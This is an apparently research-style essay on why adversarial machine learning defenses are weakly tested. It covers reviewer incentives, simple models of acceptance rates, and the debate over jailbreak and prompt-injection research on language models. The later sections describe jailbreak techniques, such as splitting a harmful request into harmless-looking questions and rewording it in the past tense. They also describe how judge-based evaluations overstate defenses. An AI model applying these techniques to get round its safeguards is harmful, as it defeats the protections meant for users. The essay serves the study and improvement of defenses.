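Even leaderboard results can fall after further attacks. Bunzel names the MeanSparse model as the most robust, with 75.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but the list at Ecosyste.ms ranks it second, at 73.1 percent. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since RobustBench accepts outside evaluations and looks for the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

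In July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, although researchers were posting about eight papers a day on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe progress on small image changes as slow after a decade of work, and partly blame weak testing. They expect the problem to be worse for language models, because it is less clear what counts as a successful attack or defense.

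## What the surge says about researchers' incentives

Researchers' incentives explain the poor testing of defenses better than they explain the number of attack papers. About three in four adversarial example papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between about 2018 and 2020 were about defenses. This is hard to square with the common argument that researchers write more attack papers than defense papers because attacks are easier to publish. That argument rests on several claims about authors, benchmarks and reviewers, some of which would lead us to expect more defense papers.

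### One success against every attack

An attacker has to find only one changed input, within the distance ε, that the model gets wrong. A defender claims that the model gets every changed input within that distance right, including those that no existing attack would find. Zhang writes that attack claims "need only be existential", while defensive claims are implicitly universal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing for language models, describes the same asymmetry and adds that measured robustness therefore depends on how much effort the tester puts into the attack.

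According to Zhang, a researcher can write a new attack paper by applying a known technique to a new target, and every newly released model is a new target. The attack may work only under favorable conditions. For example, some attacks on federated learning reconstruct private training data from participants' updates, and they work best when each update comes from a single training example. Zhang adds that reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and datasets without making the model slower or less accurate, and that a defense can cause new problems, such as weakening privacy while improving robustness.

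Attacks can also cost less than defenses. Researchers can extract a neural network by using ordinary laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip it runs on, but preventing this may require redesigned hardware. Companies that build such protections often keep them secret, so few defenses may be published even where many are in use.

Zhang infers these effects from remarks in overviews and did not measure acceptance rates or costs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly says that repeated failures made reviewers so skeptical that they now expect a defense against evasion to be "almost perfect", while they judge attacks less strictly. The only example it examines in detail is one attack paper from USENIX Security 2023.

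If reviewers were much stricter with defenses, conferences would accept a smaller percentage of them than of other papers. Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 defense submissions. The 2021 survey by Akhtar and colleagues implies that these conferences accepted about 148 defense papers in three years, or 16 per conference. The acceptance rate for defenses around 2019 would then be roughly 16 to 33 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for all submissions to ICLR 2020. This estimate is probably a little low, because it divides average acceptances over all three years by submissions from the end of the period.

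Carlini's range also fits the ICLR keyword data. If 3.6 percent of the 2,560 submissions in 2020 were about adversarial examples, and 74 percent of those were about defenses, there were about 68 defense papers. So there is no sign that machine learning reviewers were unusually hard on defenses then. They may have become stricter later, as *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* suggests, but nobody seems to have published the acceptance rates that would show it.

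### Breaking your own defense

Carlini wrote the 2020 essay after helping to break thirteen published defenses. He was most worried that they had failed in the same ways as earlier ones, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided those mistakes. He blames this partly on authors having no incentive to test thoroughly. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because reviewers don't accept negative results. Carlini thinks few authors will spend their limited time on work that nobody requires and that can only hurt their chances, but he does not accuse them of planning bad tests.

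A simple model shows how strong this incentive could be. Let a be the chance that a conference accepts a defense with an ordinary test, a′ the chance that it accepts one that has survived a thorough test, and b the probability that a thorough test breaks the defense. Thorough testing improves the author's chance of publication only if

(1 − b) × a′ > a.

If a thorough test has an 80 percent chance of breaking a defense, testing raises the chance of acceptance only if reviewers accept surviving defenses at more than five times the ordinary rate. With an ordinary acceptance rate of 26.5 percent, that is impossible because they would have to accept more than 100 percent of surviving defenses. Even if reviewers accepted every surviving defense, testing would raise the chance of acceptance only if the chance of breaking the defense was below 73.5 percent.

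The model leaves out authors' fear of a public refutation, their wish to know whether the defense works, and the possibility that they can repair a flaw they find. Authors did respond to pressure from the field, since ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but those attacks were too weak. Reviewers can easily see whether a paper contains an adaptive attack, but judging the attack's quality takes far more work.

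### A fixed game with a score

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that well over fifty defense papers had used nearly the same rules by July 2018. The attacker may change a randomly chosen image by at most ε, and the score is how often the model is wrong. Goodfellow, a coauthor of the 2018 paper, had helped introduce this problem in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions trained directly for the score, and they did not seem to carry over.

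Gilmer and colleagues conclude that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. An author who adopts them gets a dataset, a limit on how much inputs can be changed and a list of results to compare against, and only has to supply a new method that does better. The rules help attack and defense papers alike, so they would explain a large number of papers but not why attacks would outnumber defenses.

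"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" mainly argues that the problem researchers study has little to do with real attackers. It found no convincing case of a product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Spammers write messages from scratch and don't need to stay close to an existing one. A person trying to get past a face recognition checkpoint would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard.

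They also tested the best defense for the MNIST digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background around each digit, the defended network got every image wrong. They then drew a line at a random angle across each digit, without using any knowledge of the network. Finding a line that caused an error took a median of six tries. A person could still read the digits easily, but these changes were far larger than the rules allowed.

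### Reviewers who cannot check the tests

When a conference receives many submissions, some defenses will probably reach no reviewer who knows how to test them. Carlini expected this to happen to at least one or two defenses at each conference. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses, each with three reviewers, and each reviewer has a 70 percent chance of knowing how to test the defense. All three reviewers would lack that knowledge for 2.7 percent of the defenses (0.3³), or about two. If only half the reviewers had it, the number would be about nine.

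Conferences now have far more papers to review. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews for ICLR 2027, which Arbuzov and colleagues estimate took 188 working years. The average paper had just over three reviews, down from about four in the previous four years. In the example above, going from four reviewers to three would raise the chance that a defense gets no experienced reviewer from 0.8 to 2.7 percent.

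It is less clear that overload caused the poor checking. Arbuzov and colleagues looked for signs of careless reviewing and found that the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the number of papers more than doubled. This is weak evidence of careful reviewing, because three reviewers who all miss the same flaw will agree. The dates are better evidence against overload. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues re-tested failed, and the conference reviewed fewer than 1,000 papers that year.

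Security conferences have the problem too. In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted a defense whose testing code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0 percent. Carlini (2024) writes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the defense paper's own figures showed the test was wrong. Cases like these support Carlini's argument that conferences lack reviewers with the right experience, and they suggest that lighter workloads alone would not be enough.

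An experienced reviewer may also be outvoted. About three in ten ICLR papers that were not withdrawn had one review at least two points below all the others. In half of these cases, the reviewer later raised the low rating. The conference accepted 53 percent of those papers and still accepted 19 percent of the rest. The only reviewer to notice a faulty test would be in this position, although the ratings do not show how often the reviewer who gave the low rating was right.

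### Why weak checking leads to more defenses

Zhang and Carlini agree that good defenses are hard to build, but their arguments imply different numbers of defense papers. Zhang expects this difficulty to keep defenses from being published. In Carlini's account, it does little to limit publication because reviewers often can't tell a working defense from a broken one. The high proportion of defense papers at machine learning conferences fits Carlini's account better.

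Zhang's account fits security conferences, which publish at least twice as many attack papers as defense papers. Reviewers may reject more defenses, but researchers may also submit more attacks, since finding vulnerabilities is a normal part of security work. Published papers alone don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

A researcher could label all ICLR submissions on adversarial examples, including rejected ones, as attacks or defenses and compare their acceptance rates. If attacks were easier to publish, their acceptance rate would be higher even in years when defenses outnumbered them. The comparison would be stronger if it controlled for reviewers' ratings of how well each paper was written, because authors may put more effort into one kind of paper than the other.

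### Rival explanations

The growth of machine learning explains much of the increase in papers, with no need to assume a special incentive. Research on adversarial examples grew at about the same rate as AI research between 2018 and 2021. But general growth cannot explain why work on the topic increased so suddenly around 2017, or why it later fell behind the rest of the field.

Carlini attributes his early success to the easy ideas still available in 2016. This would explain both the fast start and a later slowdown, as those ideas ran out. His experience also shows that security reviewers do not always welcome attacks. When Euro S&P rejected his attack paper with Wagner, one reviewer said it was not a security paper and belonged at a machine learning conference.

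Many researchers may have been curious about why adversarial examples exist. The original discovery had no security motive, and Gilmer and colleagues cite several follow-up papers that also had none and did not measure robustness. The existing counts are a poor test of this explanation because they would miss much of the work that curiosity produced. Zhang leaves out papers that are neither attacks nor defenses, and Akhtar's survey counts only papers directly about attacks or defenses.

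There is less evidence that practical demand contributed to the surge. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organization MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked real systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports limited demand from security practitioners, because real attackers mostly use simpler methods. On intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's group, which found no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to avoid detection.

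Spam and malware are exceptions, since their authors have evaded filters for decades. Practical demand is also clearer for language models, because companies now let them read web pages and emails that an attacker may have written. It may therefore explain more of the recent work on prompt injection than of the surge that began in 2017.

Public funding came too late to start the surge. The best-known program is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), from the US defense research agency DARPA. DARPA (2019) invited researchers to a first meeting on February 6, 2019, about two years after the number of papers took off, and its *GARD* page already describes "a rapidly proliferating field". Individual awards were modest by AI industry standards. The University of Maryland received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of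 Attacks*, and Intel led a four-year project with Georgia Tech that it described as "multimillion-dollar".

Some people outside universities shared the first premise of the incentive argument. The DARPA program's description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), said that effective defenses "may prove significantly more difficult than designing new attacks". DARPA therefore paid for defenses. This funding, if it had any effect, would have lowered the ratio of attacks to defenses.

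### Zhang's replies to two objections

Zhang considers the objection that a young field may be right to publish more papers on attacks than on defenses. Researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and premature defenses can mislead people. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than earlier papers suggested, as one overview found for attacks that reconstruct private training data.

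Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years mapping several threats, including adversarial examples, so another attack is now worth less than a better defense. Zhang adds that the gap between attacks and defenses should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened until 2021. Zhang accepts that some newer areas may still need mostly attacks.

The second part of this reply is weak for adversarial examples, because much of the widening comes from a single overview of black-box attacks. The objection has a similar problem, because defenses already outnumbered attacks at machine learning conferences from 2018 to 2020, when the deep learning phase of the field was only a few years old.

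The other objection is that the field has enough defense papers but does too little to turn them into working protection. Defenses may slow a system down, cost too much or require hardware changes. Zhang concedes that this may be the main obstacle in some areas, and extends the call for better incentives to engineering, maintained benchmarks and ways for companies to share what they learn. Zhang still wants more public research, because defenses kept inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. Paper counts can't settle this objection, since most of the work of putting defenses into practice would never appear as a paper.

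### Predictions and figures

Each explanation leads us to expect a different pattern in the counts, shares or ratios.

| Explanation | Prediction | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are easier to publish | Attacks outnumber defenses at every kind of conference | True at security and vision conferences, false at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| A fixed score makes papers cheap | Papers multiply faster than results improve | About nine times as many papers from 2019 to 2024, while the best model's error rate fell by a third |
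| AI research as a whole grew | The topic keeps a constant share of AI papers | Roughly constant from 2018 to 2021, lower later |
| The easy ideas ran out | Fast growth, then a slowdown | Takeoff around 2017, slower growth by 2025 |
| Scientific curiosity | Many papers that are neither attacks nor defenses | Not counted |
| Practical demand | The share rises as companies use more AI, and tests resemble real systems | The share at ICLR fell, and four in five security papers used standard benchmark datasets |
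| Funding from GARD | American output rises after 2019 | American output was 9 percent lower in 2024 than in 2019 |
| A young field starts with attacks | Attacks lead at first, then defenses catch up | Defenses already led at machine learning conferences by 2020, and later ratios are unknown |

Some of these checks are weaker than others. The second row does not prove that a fixed score made papers easy to produce, because papers would also multiply faster than results improve if the problem were very hard. American output might have fallen further without GARD, and money from other governments could have mattered more, especially in China, where output doubled.

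The timing of the decline at ICLR does little to help us choose between the remaining explanations. The topic's share of submissions had fallen by 2024, soon after chatbots gave researchers a new and popular target. We would expect researchers to move to jailbreaks whether they choose topics where it is easy to do something new or systems that matter most to the public. The end of GARD funding may have contributed a little, since four-year projects that began soon after 2019 would have been finishing around the time of the decline.

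Reading the newer papers could help distinguish these motives. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on the ICLR blog, separates work that finds a new kind of vulnerability from work that exploits a known one slightly better. It criticizes the second kind and notes that researchers still test models with GCG, an early jailbreak method, instead of its slightly improved successors. If most jailbreak papers were of the second kind, easy novelty would be a more convincing explanation for the move.

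### The debate about language models

Rando and colleagues posted their paper in February 2025 and published it at ICML 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that adversarial research on language models is repeating the previous decade's failures with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence could count as a successful attack, although it reveals nothing new. Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images, because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. In early 2025, people still found better jailbreaks than software did.

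Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score. It blocks the answers that the judge would mark as harmful, and the harmful answers it lets through are ones that the judge also marks as harmless. Companies may also change their models without notice, so other researchers cannot always repeat a test. These problems make it harder to expose weak defenses and easier to present trivial attacks as discoveries.

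Rando and colleagues reply to four objections:

- **Researchers are finally studying real problems instead of toys.** They agree that this may explain some of the added difficulty, but still want well-defined smaller problems on which researchers can measure progress.
- **Jailbreaks are easier to prevent because some answers are never acceptable.** An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even this rule is hard to define and test.
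- **Several layers of safeguards may be enough.** They accept that layers protect users, but secret and complex systems are hard for outsiders to examine.
- **New models are already harder to attack.** This may be true on average, they reply, but most models still fail under the strongest attacks.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently reached similar conclusions and paid more attention to who would do the re-testing. Outside researchers had broken more than 50 published defenses for older models. Schwinn and colleagues thought a repeat was unlikely because language models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient, so many researchers would lack "the resources or incentive" to test other people's defenses.

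That forecast was too pessimistic, at least in part. By October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* had re-tested published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and bypassed them, using both human attackers and software. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of filters for language models, likewise says that researchers have begun correcting faulty evaluations of these defenses. AI agents have also reduced the work needed to carry out attacks. It is still unknown whether researchers re-test a larger or smaller fraction of these defenses than they did for image models.

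Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests that do not need a judge. An attacker might try to make a model use slurs, which software can detect reliably, or reveal a secret key that it gives out only after a hidden phrase. The researchers acknowledge that such tests may miss real dangers. For example, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that people found after automatic attacks had missed it. Simple problems may also become obsolete as models improve. Language also gives defenders new options, since a filter can read both the request and the answer.

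These proposals seem to conflict with the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, who complained that researchers were spending too much effort on a toy problem. Rando and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. They accept that a paper can either report a real vulnerability or improve scientific understanding, and ask authors to say which theirs is meant to do. A toy problem can serve the second purpose well, and Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly to papers that studied a toy problem and claimed to improve security. However, a simple test with a score would make papers easy to produce whatever their purpose, so the new tests could lead to as many papers with small improvements as the old one did.

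### Proposed remedies

Carlini believed that conferences accepted defenses only if they claimed to work under every threat model, which practically guaranteed that the accepted claims were false. He wanted reviewers to accept modest defenses with realistic limits. Gilmer and colleagues similarly ask authors to name at least one real system that their threat model describes. In the model above, a narrower claim lowers b, the chance that a thorough test breaks the defense, so the author risks less by testing. However, authors may choose limits that no real attacker would respect. There seems to be no study of whether reviewers have become more willing to accept narrow claims.

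**Credit for negative results.** *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences for papers that find errors in earlier research. Someone who broke one defense could then publish the result without breaking eight or ten. The track is meant for other people's mistakes, so it would help with Carlini's problem only if researchers could also submit their own failures.

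We can extend the model to see how much credit would be needed. Let r be the chance that a conference accepts a paper about the author's own failed defense, and let c be the fraction of broken defenses that reviewers catch. Assume that a thorough test finds every flaw, and that reviewers otherwise treat all defenses alike. An author who tests thoroughly publishes with probability (1 − b)a + br, and one who doesn't publishes with probability a(1 − bc). Testing pays if

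r > a × (1 − c).

If reviewers catch no broken defenses, a failed defense must be as easy to publish as one that appears to work. If they catch half of the broken ones and the chance of publishing an apparently working defense (a) is 26.5 percent, the chance of publishing a failed one (r) has to be only a little over 13 percent. Better reviewing and credit for negative results would therefore reinforce each other. Both would work even if most defenses were breakable, because the breakable share (b) cancels out.

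A track for refutations would probably also raise the attack-to-defense ratio, because most counts would label its papers as attacks. That rise would be a sign of better testing, so Zhang's ratio would be a poor way to judge the reform.

**Review tracks for defenses.** Zhang wants stronger incentives for defense research but leaves their design to future work. A separate track could mean reserved places for defenses or a group of specialist reviewers. Reserved places would do little good at machine learning conferences, which already publish more defenses than attacks and have accepted many broken defenses. Specialist reviewers would directly address the acceptance of broken defenses. In the earlier example with 75 defenses, raising the proportion of experienced reviewers from 70 to 90 percent would reduce the number of defenses with no experienced reviewer from about two per conference to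 one every 13 conferences. Finding enough specialists would be hard, since the same people write many of the submissions.

The ICLR blog post proposes that conferences accept jailbreak papers mainly when they reveal a new vulnerability or break a defense believed to be robust. It cites research on buffer overflows, a classic software flaw, where the important later papers found fundamentally new ways to exploit them. This standard would reduce the number of attack papers without improving defenses.

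GARD produced a testing platform called Armory, a set of typical defenses for researchers to practice attacking, and a dataset of physical patches. It also extended IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DARPA (2021) said Armory would let researchers repeat tests under changed conditions. Better tools expose inflated results, as AutoAttack did for image models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that fixing bugs in existing tools for language models raised the measured success of attacks by up to 28 percent, so the bugs had made some defenses look stronger than they were.

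There is more evidence for shared tools than for the other remedies, but it shows that they correct measurements, not that defenses improve. A standard attack can also miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%*, even a strong attack does not correct the error of crediting a filter for refusals that the language model would have made without it.

Written advice alone has had limited success. Researchers published detailed guidance on evaluating defenses in 2019, but the failures that Tramèr and colleagues reported a year later followed the same pattern as earlier ones. A conference could test whether specialist review helps by assigning specialist reviewers to a random half of its defense submissions and re-testing the accepted defenses from both halves a year later.
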